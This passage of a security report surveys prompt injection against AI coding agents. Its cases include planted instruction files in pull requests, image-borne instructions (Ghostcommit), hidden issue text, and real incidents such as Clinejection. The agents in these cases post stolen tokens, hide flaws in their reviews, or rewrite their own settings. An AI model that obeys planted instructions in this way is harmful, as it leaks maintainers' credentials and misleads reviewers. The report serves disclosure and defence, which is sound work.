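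Isbarov and colleagues ran the Claude and Codex workflows on pull_request and changed only Gemini's to pull_request_target, because pull requests from forks otherwise get no secrets. But GitHub's rules would also deny a fork's run the API key that Claude or Codex normally needs, and would leave it with a token that can't post a comment. The paper doesn't explain how the Claude and Codex workflows ran despite these restrictions. The results for these two are good evidence of what the harness and model do once a file from an unmerged change is on the runner, but weaker evidence that a stranger with a fork could steal a useful token from a public project that uses the plain pull_request trigger.

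The new checkout default may block part of the attack on Gemini. Under pull_request_target, an outside contributor's GEMINI.md reaches the runner only if the workflow fetches the proposed change. Since June, the standard checkout step has blocked that fetch unless maintainers opt out. Isbarov and colleagues warn that any of their results may have changed since the providers learned of the flaws.

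### What five runs can show

On GitHub, every attack either succeeded in all five runs on a given model or failed in all five, which is unusually consistent for language models. To test whether the results depended on the exact wording, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 write ten paraphrases of each of two attacks for both routes, and ran each one once on claude-sonnet-4-5. All 20 paraphrases in an instruction file succeeded, and all 20 in a description failed.

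Five failures still can't show that an attack never works. If an attack really succeeded one time in ten, it would fail five times in a row with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. Isbarov and colleagues calculate the possible range with the Wilson interval, a standard method for estimating a rate from a small sample. When all n runs fail, the upper end of the 95 per cent interval is

z² ÷ (n + z²), where z = 1.96.

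For five runs without a success, the upper limit is 3.84 ÷ 8.84, or about 43 per cent. An attack that fails five times out of five could therefore still work 43 per cent of the time, and by the same calculation one that succeeds all five times could work only 57 per cent of the time. Lowering the upper limit to 1 per cent would take about 380 runs without a success, assuming the runs are independent.

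This uncertainty matters more for the attacks that failed than for those that succeeded. Even a rate of 57 per cent would be a serious flaw in an agent that holds credentials, so the exact figure hardly changes what a maintainer should do. But a project that chose claude-opus-4-7 because of its zeros could be relying on a model that follows a planted file quite often. An attacker can also open another pull request after each failure.

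### Stolen credentials

In the thefts, the planted instruction made the agent look for a credential on the runner and include it in its review comment. The comment was the outgoing channel in Willison's lethal trifecta, so blocking the runner's internet access would not have prevented the thefts.

The agents took the GITHUB_TOKEN from files on the runner, including the settings file where the checkout step stores it. Google's workflow turned off that storage, but its agent still found the token in a temporary folder. Google's harness also withholds the Gemini API key from the commands its agent runs, but an agent that followed the planted file's instructions recovered the key from another part of the running system.

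The damage depends on which credential the attacker obtains. A GITHUB_TOKEN with write access could let an attacker change the repository while the job is running. A read-only token for a public repository gives an attacker little, since anyone can already read the code. An attacker with a stolen model key can run up charges on the project's account until someone cancels the key.

### Corrupted review verdicts

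The second kind of attack does not require the agent to have a credential or be able to run commands. The test change added a module to protect a website against forged requests, but the time the module took to compare secret values could help an attacker guess the secret. Claude reported the flaw when there was no planted file. When the same pull request included a CLAUDE.md that excluded this kind of problem from the review, Claude commented only on matters unrelated to security and described the comparisons as appropriate.

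The harm depends on how much weight the project gives the review. If the agent can approve or merge changes, the flaw may go straight into the product. If a maintainer decides, the favourable review is only misleading advice, though a busy maintainer may read the code less carefully after seeing it. Isbarov and colleagues counted a missed flaw as a successful attack in both cases and did not measure how maintainers respond to such reviews.

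This attack is also harder to detect than token theft, because a review that misses a flaw looks like an ordinary mistake, while a token in a public comment is evidence that something went wrong.

### Wasted spending

The third kind of attack used a very long pull request description to make the agent do a large amount of work. It succeeded in all four workflows, including on claude-opus-4-7, which had resisted every other attack. The model has less reason to refuse because the attack only adds more of the work it was already doing.

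GitHub caps a pull request description at 65,536 characters, or about 22,100 tokens for Claude Opus 4.7. The harness resends the whole conversation to the model at every step, so the project pays for the same description several times. One attack cost $1.11 when the model complied and $0.32 when it refused. Isbarov and colleagues estimate that 100 such pull requests would cost $32 to $111 and use 400 minutes of runner time, but they did not run a campaign of that size.

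That would be a nuisance for most companies and a larger problem for a volunteer project with a small budget. Filing 100 huge pull requests would be conspicuous, and GitHub might limit the account first. This is the easiest harm in the study to cause and the least serious.

### GitLab and Hugging Face

Services other than GitHub can also expose an agent to a stranger's instruction file. Isbarov and colleagues repeated two of the Claude attacks on GitLab, which also hosts code and runs pipelines, and on Hugging Face, a site best known for sharing AI models. The table shows how many of five runs succeeded.

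| Attack and route | GitHub | GitLab | Hugging Face |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hide a flaw, instruction file | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Hide a flaw, pull request description | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Steal a token, instruction file | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Steal a token, pull request description | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The file route worked every time on all three platforms. On Hugging Face, the theft also worked through the description, but the same text failed on the other two platforms. The researchers suggest that the Hugging Face agent may not separate user content from operator guidance, which would give a description as much authority as an instruction file. They did not inspect the agent's internals to check.

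They also wrote the GitLab and Hugging Face workflows themselves, whereas the GitHub ones came from the vendors. The results therefore show that the attack can work on another platform under the same conditions, but not that GitLab's own review product is vulnerable. The results also show that a model's resistance to text in a description can depend on how the agent around it is set up.

### Why simulators misjudged these attacks

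Researchers usually test agents in simulators because real runs are slow and may cause damage. A simulator gives the agent mock tools, like those Greshake and colleagues used in their tests.

Isbarov and colleagues tested whether three such simulators, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, predict the results of live runs. They combined ten attack tasks with five Claude and Gemini models and two jobs, reviewing a pull request and repairing a failed build. Of the 69 combinations that worked in every simulator, the attack succeeded in live runs for 14 and failed for 55.

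| Simulator | Real successes it missed, of 14 | Real failures it predicted as successes, of 55 | Agreement with live runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentDojo | 10 (71.4%) | 8 (14.5%) | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 14 (100%) | 0 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 14 (100%) | 0 | 79.7% |

The simulators missed attacks mainly because they had no real runner. On GitHub, the checkout step leaves a token in a settings file, and an agent that reads the file finds it. In a simulator, the agent may follow the planted instruction just as it would on GitHub, but the file doesn't exist, so the mock tool returns nothing and the simulator records a failed attack.

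AgentDojo's false alarms had the opposite cause, because its mock tools let through some attacks that real barriers stop. For example, a live runner can hide the token from the commands an agent runs or block a connection to an outside server, and AgentDojo reproduces neither restriction.

InjecAgent and ToolEmu agreed with the live runs more often than AgentDojo did, even though they detected none of the successful attacks. Most attacks failed in the live runs, so a simulator that always predicts failure gets 55 of 69 right, or 79.7 per cent. A security team that chose a tool by overall agreement would therefore pick one that missed every successful attack.

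The 71.4 per cent figure applies only to this set of attacks. Six of the ten tasks relied on something that exists only on a live runner, so the set was bound to expose this weakness. With only 14 successes, the 95 per cent interval runs from 45 to 88 per cent. None of the three simulators was designed for deployment pipelines, and a simulator with a realistic runner would probably do better.

A live run can also show that an attack that looks dangerous on paper doesn't work for outsiders. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers used to suggest attacks, proposed one against an agent that repairs failed builds. An instruction in a test's error message would make the agent move a release tag, the label that marks which version of the code users should download, to code that nobody had reviewed. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. The workflow never started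 when the attack came from a stranger's fork, because it needs information that GitHub leaves out for pull requests from forks. Someone who already has permission to push code to the repository could still use the attack.

### NVIDIA's test and OpenAI's reply

OpenAI had considered a related attack in 2025, when NVIDIA's AI Red Team reported a test of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. In the test, described in NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, the team wrote a small program that prints a greeting and gave it a malicious dependency, an outside code package that the program uses. They then asked Codex to change the greeting. When the dependency's code ran, it detected Codex and wrote a new AGENTS.md into the project.

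Codex followed the file. It inserted a five-minute delay into the program, left the greeting unchanged and opened a pull request whose summary didn't mention the delay. The agent had no internet access, but this kind of sabotage didn't require it.

NVIDIA reported this to OpenAI on 1 July 2025. OpenAI asked what the attack added to an ordinary compromised dependency and whether a reviewer would see the delay among the changed lines. On 19 August, OpenAI concluded that the attack did not add significantly to the risk of a compromised dependency, and it planned no changes. NVIDIA calls this a fair assessment but argues that agents add a new dimension to an existing risk.

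OpenAI's reply is mostly convincing for NVIDIA's test. The attacker's code was already running inside the program and could have caused a five-minute delay without Codex. A person who read the changed lines would also have seen the delay and noticed that the greeting was still the same. But the agent does give the attacker an added advantage by writing the harmful change into the project's own code, where it would remain even if the bad dependency were later removed.

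The reply doesn't apply to the attacks in GitInject. A malicious dependency works only after the attacker has compromised a package the project already uses or persuaded someone to add a new one. In GitInject's scenarios, the instruction file comes from an unmerged pull request, which a stranger can open without anyone's agreement and without having run any code beforehand.

The risk an agent adds depends on what an unmerged pull request could do without one. If a workflow holds secrets and builds a stranger's code, that code can steal the secrets directly, so an instruction file in the pull request adds little risk. The agent matters more when the workflow holds secrets but only reads the stranger's files. GitHub's guide accepts such a workflow as long as it treats the code purely as data and never executes it, and without an agent the pull request would have no obvious way to reach the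 secrets. If an agent reads the files, however, its harness can load the stranger's instruction file as guidance, and the agent may use its own tools to hand over a credential.

OpenAI's comparison of a planted instruction file to a malicious dependency fits corrupted reviews even less well. Projects use reviews partly to catch malicious dependencies, and a planted instruction file can make the reviewer miss one, or any other flaw in the same change.

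Anthropic fixed a similar flaw in its Claude Code Action. OSV's *CVE-2026-47751*, an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, describes how versions before 1.0.74 loaded a configuration file from an unmerged pull request and started whatever tools it listed. This let a stranger run code on the runner and steal secrets. The attack is more direct than a planted instruction because it doesn't depend on the model following one. Anthropic's fix replaces the contributor's copies of certain configuration files with the versions from the pull request's target branch before the agent starts. A further change treats CLAUDE.md files the same way, so that the agent follows guidance maintainers have already merged.

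## An image in a code repository that instructs a coding agent

In July 2026 Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the ASSET Research Group at the University of Missouri-Kansas City published Ghostcommit, an attack that combines an instruction written in an image with an agent instruction file. It makes a coding agent copy the secrets in a project's .env file into code that goes into the repository. Developers use the .env file to keep settings and secrets, such as database passwords and API keys, on their own machines, and they normally leave it out of the repository so that nobody else sees it. *AI Security Incident Case*, by the security company NSFOCUS, dates the disclosure to 11 July and describes the result as the theft of everything in the file.

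### From a merged picture to leaked secrets

In GitInject's file attacks, the agent followed the attacker's instructions while it was reviewing the attacker's pull request. Ghostcommit works later, on an agent that is helping someone else. Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026) outlines the parts: an image that holds the instructions, an AGENTS.md file that points to it, and a later task during which the agent follows them. In a typical case, the steps would be:

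1. The attacker opens a pull request that adds the picture and the pointer to it.
2. A maintainer merges the pull request.
3. Some time afterwards, a developer on the project asks a coding agent for something unrelated, such as a function that converts miles to kilometres. The harness loads AGENTS.md as guidance for the project.
4. The agent opens the picture because the guidance refers to it, and the model reads the words.
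5. The agent reads the .env file and writes its contents into the new code along with the function.
6. The developer publishes the code, and anyone who can read it can recover the secrets.

The automated reviewers that the researchers tested did not flag the image.

A trusted developer triggers the attack by making an ordinary request, and the attacker doesn't have to be online or know when it happens. Anthropic's fix of loading only guidance that maintainers have already merged doesn't stop Ghostcommit, because the attack runs only after maintainers have merged the attacker's file.

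Here, the code the agent writes is the outgoing channel in Willison's lethal trifecta. An agent with no internet access could still write a secret into a source file, which the developer would then upload during normal work.

### What has to go right for the attacker

Ghostcommit works only if the maintainers merge the attacker's pull request. Anyone who reads the changed files can see a new AGENTS.md, or a new line in an existing one, and a careful maintainer may ask why a stranger wants agents to read an image.

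The agent must also be able to open images. Some harnesses pass an image to the model when the agent requests it. Others give the agent only text or use a model that doesn't accept images, so the model never receives the instruction.

Finally, the agent must be able to read the secrets. A developer's computer often has an .env file in the project folder, which the agent can read like any other file. A pipeline runner usually starts from a fresh copy of the repository, which won't include an .env file if the project has kept it out. Workflows commonly supply secrets to the runner in other ways, so the attack as designed fits a developer's machine better than a runner. An attacker could write the instruction for a runner instead, but the Ghostcommit results wouldn't measure how often that version works.

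To steal the secrets, the attacker must also see the code afterwards, which is easy if the repository is public. If it is private, the secrets might stay among people who already had access, unless the company distributes a product that includes the code.

InkJect (DeepKeep, 2026) avoids the first of these obstacles because the attacker can own the repository that holds the image and so needs no maintainer's approval. The attacker does have to persuade a developer to use the repository. The attack also doesn't depend on finding secrets.

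### How closely projects read proposed changes

To judge how hard it would be to get such a change merged, Chattopadhyay and Ediga checked whether pull requests received a "substantive review" rather than a perfunctory one. According to NSFOCUS, they sampled 6,480 pull requests from the preceding 90 days in 300 of the most active public repositories.

Any such measure depends heavily on how it defines a substantive review. A maintainer who reads every line, finds nothing wrong and clicks "approve" leaves the same public record as one who approves without reading. Both reviews would count as insubstantial if the definition required specific comments, and as substantive if any approval were enough.

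The survey's results also depend on who submitted the pull requests. In an active project, many come from the maintainers themselves or from programs that update dependencies, and colleagues may approve these with little scrutiny because they trust the source. A stranger's first contribution may get much closer attention. The survey is therefore evidence of weak review in general, but an attacker would care about how often maintainers merge a newcomer's change to an instruction file without reading it properly. The 300 repositories also provide little evidence about small projects with a single maintainer, who may have no one else to review changes.

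### Eleven pairings of tool and model

The researchers tested the agent's part of the chain on eleven combinations of coding tool and model, ten times each. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, leaked the secrets with several of the models. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, refused with every model tested.

Comparing Claude Code with Cursor is partly a comparison of different companies' models, because Cursor lets its users choose among models from several companies, while people mostly run Claude Code with Anthropic's own. Better results with Claude Code therefore don't necessarily mean that its harness is safer than Cursor's. The harness could still make a difference, since it controls which instruction files to load, whether to pass on images, what standing instructions the model receives and whether the agent may read an .env file without asking.

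Running the same model in both tools is a better test. If a Claude model leaked in Cursor but refused in Claude Code, with the same repository and request, the cause would have to be the surrounding software. If it refused in both, the model would be the likelier explanation. Comparing models within Cursor helps show the model's effect, because the harness stays mostly the same. Cursor leaked under several models but not necessarily all of them, so neither the tool's name nor the model's name is enough to predict the outcome.

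A run that ends without a leak shows some resistance if the model read the picture, recognised the instruction as suspicious and refused. A model that never opened the picture might still leak after a software update that makes the harness better at handling images. Claude Code's refusals are the more reassuring kind of result, although they concern one conspicuous request. Copying passwords into source code is bad practice whoever asks for it, so a model can refuse without working out where the instruction came from. It has less reason to refuse an instruction to add a plausible feature, as in InkJect.

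Other tests of Anthropic's tools had worse results. In GitInject, two older Claude models running in the company's pipeline agent followed a planted instruction file and posted a token. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack on Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and on OpenAI's Codex, with GPT-5.5. When the user asks the agent to check an outside code library for security problems, instructions scattered through the library's source code lead the agent to run the attacker's code on the user's machine. The attack doesn't require an instruction file. It works with the tools' standard settings in the modes that let them proceed with less supervision ("auto-mode" in Claude Code and "auto-review" in Codex).

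That attack differs from Ghostcommit in its task, wording and goal, so the two results don't conflict. But they show that Claude Code's record in Ghostcommit does not mean it is immune to planted instructions in general.

### What ten runs can show

GitInject ran each attack half as many times as the ten runs per pairing here, but by the same Wilson formula, a pairing with no leaks in ten runs could still have a true leak rate of up to about 28 per cent. Even if failures were much rarer than that, a developer who uses an agent every day would soon encounter one.

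Small samples are even worse for ranking the models. If one pairing leaks in three runs of ten and another in seven, the 95 per cent intervals are 11 to 60 per cent and 40 to 89 per cent respectively. The intervals overlap, so the order could be partly luck. Leaks in even a few runs prove that a pairing is vulnerable, which is more useful than a ranking to someone deciding whether to give an agent access to real secrets.

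More runs would narrow these ranges but not show how the agents respond to a different picture, a differently worded pointer or another coding task. An attacker can try many versions on their own copy of the tool before submitting one. The runs also start after the merge, so the leak rate is the chance of theft only for a project that has already accepted the attacker's files. For a project in general, the chance is the leak rate multiplied by the chance that its maintainers would accept the change.

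### Has image injection reached real repositories?

Ghostcommit and InkJect were researchers' demonstrations. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* provides the best evidence of what people actually plant on GitHub. It is a census of about 143 million issues, pull requests and comments, including every public issue and pull request created between June and September 2026 and archived material going back to August 2025. Its researchers, Gabi Nakibly and Zvika Babo, also examined the README files (introductory pages) of the two million most-starred repositories.

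The researchers looked for text that GitHub doesn't display to people but an agent receives in the raw file. About 4.9 million of the issues, pull requests and comments contained such text. Most of it was harmless, such as notes to human editors, so they used two language models to pick out text aimed at AI agents and then removed passages that came from a project's own templates. They checked the remaining 5,251 items by hand.

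Of these, 2,281 contained hidden text meant for agents, but only 43 were attacks, or about one in every 3.3 million items scanned. In two-thirds of the 2,281, projects were using the text to coordinate their own agents. The README files contained four more attacks, two of which were renamed copies of the other two. There were fewer than 43 attackers, since one account posted the same request in eleven of its own repositories, asking visiting agents to star all its projects and follow it.

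The attacks were rare, but 24 of the 43 addressed a particular agent that the project ran, and 19 tried to steal secrets. When the researchers replayed all 43 offline against five models, one small, fast model carried out 19 per cent of them.

The census would have missed Ghostcommit. Its detector finds several kinds of hidden text but doesn't read words inside images. The census also covers the titles and descriptions of pull requests, not the files they change, so it would not have examined a new AGENTS.md. Even if it had, it would have missed the pointer to the picture, because that text is visible. The census therefore doesn't show whether anyone has used an image to attack a real repository, and its 43 attacks can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

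The attacks it did find suggest why images may be uncommon. Thirty-nine of the 43 were in issues, which anyone can open and which a project's agent may read within minutes. Attackers who use issues don't need anyone to merge anything, and hidden text is easier to prepare than an image that works after resizing. Images could become more common if more projects remove hidden text before their agents see it. In the replay, removing it stopped every attack, but the same filter would not affect images.

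Planted images would be harder to search for than hidden text. Repositories contain many screenshots, diagrams and logos with legitimate words in them, and a detector would have to distinguish an instruction for an agent from a picture of a settings menu. Automated judgement was unreliable even with plain text, where the researchers confirmed only 32 of the 1,019 items that the second model labelled as attacks. It would take less work to start with agent instruction files that refer to an image and inspect those images by hand. This would find copies of Ghostcommit, but not an image like InkJect's, which the agent retrieves along with the rest of a repository.

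## Attacks on real software projects and their tools

Between December 2025 and October 2026, researchers reported weaknesses in coding agents that real projects use. In one case, an intruder published an altered version of a real product. The cases differ in what went wrong. In a model failure, the model follows an instruction from someone with no authority to give it. In a harness failure, the software around the model allows something it should block, such as a run started by a stranger. A project can also weaken its own protection by giving an agent more access than its job requires.

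### PromptPwnd

In December 2025 the security company Aikido described a pattern it called PromptPwnd, in which projects used agents to sort new issues and their workflows copied each issue's text directly into the agent's prompt. The main example in Daelman's *PromptPwnd* is Google's repository for the Gemini command-line tool. Its agent could run only commands that printed text or viewed, edited or commented on an issue, but it had access to a Gemini API key, a Google Cloud token and a GITHUB_TOKEN that could change code.

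Google's workflow passed the issue's title and body to the agent as environment variables, which are named values that a program can look up. This stops the runner from executing an issue's text as a command, but the model still reads the text and can follow instructions in it.

Aikido tested the attack on a private copy of the repository with test credentials. It filed an issue containing planted instructions, and the agent added the credentials to the issue. Anyone able to read the issue could have copied them. Limiting the agent to four commands didn't prevent this, because it could still edit issues. Google fixed the flaw within four days of Aikido's report.

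The agents from Anthropic and OpenAI were safer by default, because they started only for users with write access to the repository. Projects could turn this check off, but OpenAI's agent became vulnerable only if they also changed a second setting. Aikido, which sells a scanner for such errors, says the pattern affected at least five Fortune 500 companies, but it had confirmed a working attack in only some of the workflows it found.

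### Clinejection

The makers of Cline, the open-source coding agent that also appears in the GitInject tests, added an issue-sorting agent to their repository on 21 December 2025. It ran on Anthropic's Claude Code Action with Claude Opus 4.5. They allowed it to run shell commands and turned off the check on who could start it, so anyone with a GitHub account could start it by opening an issue. The workflow copied the issue's title into the agent's task.

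The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the flaw later that month. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes a test on a copy of the repository, in which an issue's title told the agent to install a software package that Khan controlled. Packages can contain a script that runs during installation, so the agent ran Khan's code without the model reading it. Claude complied in every attempt, though Khan doesn't say how many attempts he made.

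Running code in this workflow did not give an attacker direct access to Cline's releases. The agent's GITHUB_TOKEN couldn't change the code, and the only other secret it held was the API key for the model. Khan's route to the publishing credentials went through the build cache, where GitHub stores files such as downloaded packages so that later runs don't have to fetch them again:

1. The attacker opens an issue, and its title leads the agent to run the attacker's code.
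2. That code replaces packages in the project's cache with altered ones.
3. At about 2 a.m. UTC, a separate workflow builds the nightly test version of Cline. It loads the altered packages from the cache and so runs the attacker's code too.
4. The code copies the credentials that the nightly workflow uses to publish.

The second step works because all workflows on a project's default branch share a cache, even those that don't need it. A workflow can't overwrite a cache entry, but GitHub deletes old entries when the cache is too full, which frees their names for new ones. In November 2025 GitHub began deleting them immediately instead of once a day, which made the attack much faster.

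The nightly credentials could also publish Cline's main releases. On the two marketplaces that distribute Cline's editor extension, a token covers all of a publisher's products. On npm, the public registry for JavaScript packages, a token can be limited to a single package, but Cline used the same package for the nightly and main versions of its command-line tool.

### The unauthorised release

Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company over the next five weeks. He published his findings on 9 February. Cline removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials, according to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), the company's account of the incident. But it deleted the wrong npm token, and the management page it used to check showed no active tokens even though the exposed one still worked.

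The next day, someone wrote to Khan anonymously, claiming to have working credentials for Cline. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied on 11 February that it had replaced all of them. But one npm token still worked, and on 17 February an intruder used it to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The program was unchanged, but installing it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. Cline released a clean version and revoked the token about eight hours later.

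Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* cites the security company StepSecurity's estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads in that time. The attack did not affect the editor extension, which Cline says had passed 5 million installs. The harm was small because the intruder chose a harmless addition, but they could have used the same token to publish a program that stole passwords from everyone who installed it.

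The evidence for the steps leading to this release varies in strength:

| Step | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| A stranger could make the agent run code | Khan did this in a copy of the repository, and Cline accepts that the flaw existed |
| An intruder used an issue title to get in | Khan considers this the most obvious route but says it is unclear |
| An intruder altered the cache | Nightly runs failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way characteristic of a cache-poisoning tool that Khan had published |
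| The intruder took the npm token from the nightly workflow | This is the likely explanation, but neither Khan nor Cline traces the theft |
| An intruder published version 2.3.0 with that token | Cline confirms it |

Some accounts are more definite than this evidence allows. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) states that an unknown actor exploited the same flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. The intruder did use the token that day, but Cline had already removed the agent, so any prompt injection must have happened earlier. If the failed runs do mark the theft, it happened about a month after Khan first warned Cline and before he published anything. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that prompt injection was reportedly used.

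Clinejection is a confirmed compromise of a real product, and prompt injection was probably the first step. The model's failure would have mattered much less without the shell access, shared cache and interchangeable tokens. Cline addressed those weaknesses by removing its issue-sorting agents and no longer using caches in workflows that hold publishing credentials. It also replaced its long-lived npm token with a system in which the release workflow proves its identity each time it publishes.

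### Comment and Control

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan reported that the same method worked against agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. *Comment and Control* (Guan, 2026) describes demonstrations, some done with researchers from Johns Hopkins University, and reports no theft from a real project. The name refers to the attacker's use of GitHub both to send the instructions and to collect the credentials, without needing a server.

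| Agent | Where the attacker put the instruction | Where the credentials appeared | Vendor's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | Title of a pull request | Comment on the pull request | Blocked one command, added warnings to the documentation and paid $100 |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | Title of an issue, and comments on it | Public comment | Paid $1,337 |
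| Copilot Agent (GitHub) | Hidden text in an issue | New pull request | Closed the report, then reopened it and paid $500 |

The Anthropic and Google agents could start automatically when someone opened a pull request or an issue. Copilot started only when a person assigned it an issue, but that person would see just the harmless part of the text.

Copilot also had the strongest harness of the three. GitHub withheld secrets from the commands the agent ran, scanned the agent's changes for credentials before uploading them, and restricted its internet connections to an approved list. The attack still succeeded, partly because the agent could reach secrets held by other programs on the same runner and needed to upload its work to GitHub. GitHub first told Guan that it couldn't reproduce the problem, but later called it a known design limitation and said it was looking for ways to restrict access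 further.

Anthropic rated the flaw in its reviewer 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard scale for the severity of software flaws, but said the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". That position is reasonable if only trusted people can submit changes to the reviewer. GitHub's default rules for forks offer some protection, but not in projects that use pull_request_target. Guan objects that blocking one command leaves others that can reveal the same secrets. He recommends listing the few tools an agent may use and refusing everything else.

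*Agents hooked into GitHub can steal creds* (Lyons, 2026) reports that none of the three companies published an advisory or requested an entry in the public list of vulnerabilities. Guan told Lyons that some users had pinned their workflows to a vulnerable version. Those users would not get an automatic update, and without an advisory they might not know they needed to update.

### Two flaws in Anthropic's pipeline agent

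Two reports from June 2026 concern the Claude Code Action, the agent Cline had used. The first, RyotaK's *Poisoning Claude Code* (2026), shows how a stranger could start the agent even in projects that had kept the check on write access. The check automatically approved any GitHub App, a type of program that can act on GitHub under its own name. Its designers presumably assumed that a project's administrators had installed the app. But anyone can create an app, and GitHub lets it open issues in public repositories where nobody has installed it. Only one of the agent's two modes had a second check that caught this.

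The harness wrongly accepted the stranger's input, and the model then failed too. In RyotaK's demonstration, Claude followed instructions in an issue, read the secrets on the runner and wrote them back into the issue. The secrets included credentials that the attacker could exchange with Anthropic's server for a token with write access to the repository's code and workflows.

Anthropic's repository for the Claude Code Action used a similar workflow. An attacker could have altered the agent's code there and reached the projects that used the action. A project that had pinned the action to an older version in its workflow would have avoided the altered code, but Guan found that pinning can also leave a project without security fixes.

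RyotaK also found that an example workflow Anthropic provided for sorting issues let anyone start the agent, although Anthropic's documentation called that setting a significant security risk. The agent posted a public summary of its work, so an attacker could make it reveal a token for editing issues. The attacker could then wait for a maintainer to open an issue asking Claude for help, and change the issue's text before Claude read it. The check would pass because the maintainer had opened the issue, even though the instructions came from the attacker.

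In January, Anthropic fixed the app flaw in four days. Over the following months it turned off the public summaries by default, made the agent ignore text edited after a run had started, and removed secrets from the environment of commands Claude launched. It rated the flaws 7.8 on CVSS and paid RyotaK $4,800, far more than Guan received for a flaw with a higher score. RyotaK still advises against letting strangers start the agent. By then he had reported about 50 ways around Claude Code's permission system.

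Microsoft found a gap in the last of Anthropic's fixes. The harness ran shell commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment from which it had removed the secrets, but the agent's file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox, in the main program, which still held the secrets. In a laboratory test, a planted instruction led Claude to use that tool to obtain the project's API key. Microsoft reported this on 29 April, and on 5 May Anthropic blocked the tool from opening the relevant files.

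Claude tends to refuse to reveal a key, but Microsoft's wording got it to comply. A more cautious model might have refused, and a harness that kept the key out of every tool's reach would have protected the key whether or not the model complied.

Microsoft began this research after seeing injection attempts in public repositories. In one, someone opened an issue in a copy of a large documentation project, disguised as a feature request. The agent responded by adding hidden code to a page. If a maintainer had merged the change and published the page, the code would have stolen visitors' login sessions. Microsoft believes the person was using the copy to test which instructions worked. *Claude Code Action Hijack* (Vazquez-Elsayed) reports that a bot called HackerBot-Claw probed projects at Microsoft, Datadog and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation for similar configuration errors.

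### The August findings and two public vulnerability records

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, the company Novee presented flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Underhill reports in *Black Hat 2026* that a single issue filed by a stranger could be enough to exploit them, and that Novee found them in the vendors' own repositories, where the agents ran in default configurations. The vendors knew these agents best, so the flaws are hard to dismiss as mistakes by inexperienced users.

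Public records describe two harness flaws in Anthropic's and Google's tools, both fixed before the conference. CVE-2026-54316 affected Claude Code's web-fetching tool. The tool normally asks for permission before visiting an unfamiliar site, but Anthropic had approved all of Hugging Face in advance, including pages that anyone could create. MITRE's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) explains that an attacker could use requests to such pages to send out files or secrets that Claude could read.

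The attacker first had to get an instruction into Claude's context and have the model follow it. The flaw supplied only the outgoing channel, which helps explain its medium severity score of 6.0 in OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026). Version 2.1.163 fixed the flaw. MITRE's record listed no known exploitation as of 23 June.

The other flaw, CVE-2026-12537, was that Google's Gemini tool, when run in a pipeline, automatically trusted its working folder and loaded settings from it. If that folder contained a stranger's pull request, a malicious settings file could run code on the runner before the sandbox started. As with the configuration-file flaw in Anthropic's Claude Code Action, the attack did not require the model to follow any instructions.

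*CVE-2026-12537* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, scores the flaw 10.0, the maximum, under CVSS version 4 but 7.8 under version 3. The difference comes from the scoring method, and neither score measures how often anyone exploited the flaw.

Google had released its fix in April. The tool now requires someone to mark a folder as trusted before it loads the settings, even though this could break existing pipelines. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-37208* reproduces Google's description of a related fault. In the mode that skips approval requests, the tool ignored detailed limits on shell commands, so a project whose settings appeared to allow only printing text in fact allowed any command.

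### A planted file in a Downloads folder

In October 2026 the company Forever Security reported finding a malicious AGENTS.md file on a customer's computer. The file contained instructions for Codex to install function-color, a harmful npm package, but Forever's software stopped the installation. Nobody knew how the file had arrived, but it was in the Downloads folder, where a website can save a file without the user's approval.

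Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* describes the tests that followed. Codex loads an AGENTS.md only from a folder it trusts, and it trusts Downloads once the user has worked there. When the researchers opened Codex in that folder and gave it any task, it changed its own settings and then ran the attacker's program in more than 90 per cent of attempts. In most tests, the program was a harmless substitute that opened a calculator. The changed settings applied to the whole computer, so the attacker's command ran again in every later Codex session, in any project.

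For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a CLAUDE.md with instructions to redirect the agent's requests from Anthropic to a server they controlled. Claude made the change about half the time. The requests contained the user's login token, which let the researchers take over the account. In about a fifth of tests, they also ran code on the computer during the same session.

The two rates can't be used to rank the products, because the attacks were meant to trigger different actions. The researchers found Claude much harder to fool and had to design another attack to reach the 50 per cent rate. The article omits the number of attempts and whether a person approved the settings change, as Claude Code normally requires.

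OpenAI and Anthropic could do more to prevent this attack, though the researchers argue that they have nothing to patch because an agent that follows the instruction file in its folder is working as intended. A harness could refuse to load instruction files from the Downloads folder, or require separate approval before an agent changes settings that affect other projects. Until then, users can protect themselves by not starting an agent in that folder. Forever says about half of its customers run agents there, but it sells agent security, so its customers may not be typical.

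### What the cases have in common

The table separates what the model did from what the harness or the project's settings allowed.

| Case | Did the model follow a planted instruction? | What did the harness or settings allow? | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PromptPwnd | Yes | An agent with secrets could edit public issues | Demonstration |
| Clinejection | Yes, in Khan's tests | Strangers could reach a shell and a cache shared with releases | Actual compromise, first step unproven |
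| Comment and Control | Yes | Agents could read secrets and post them on GitHub | Demonstration |
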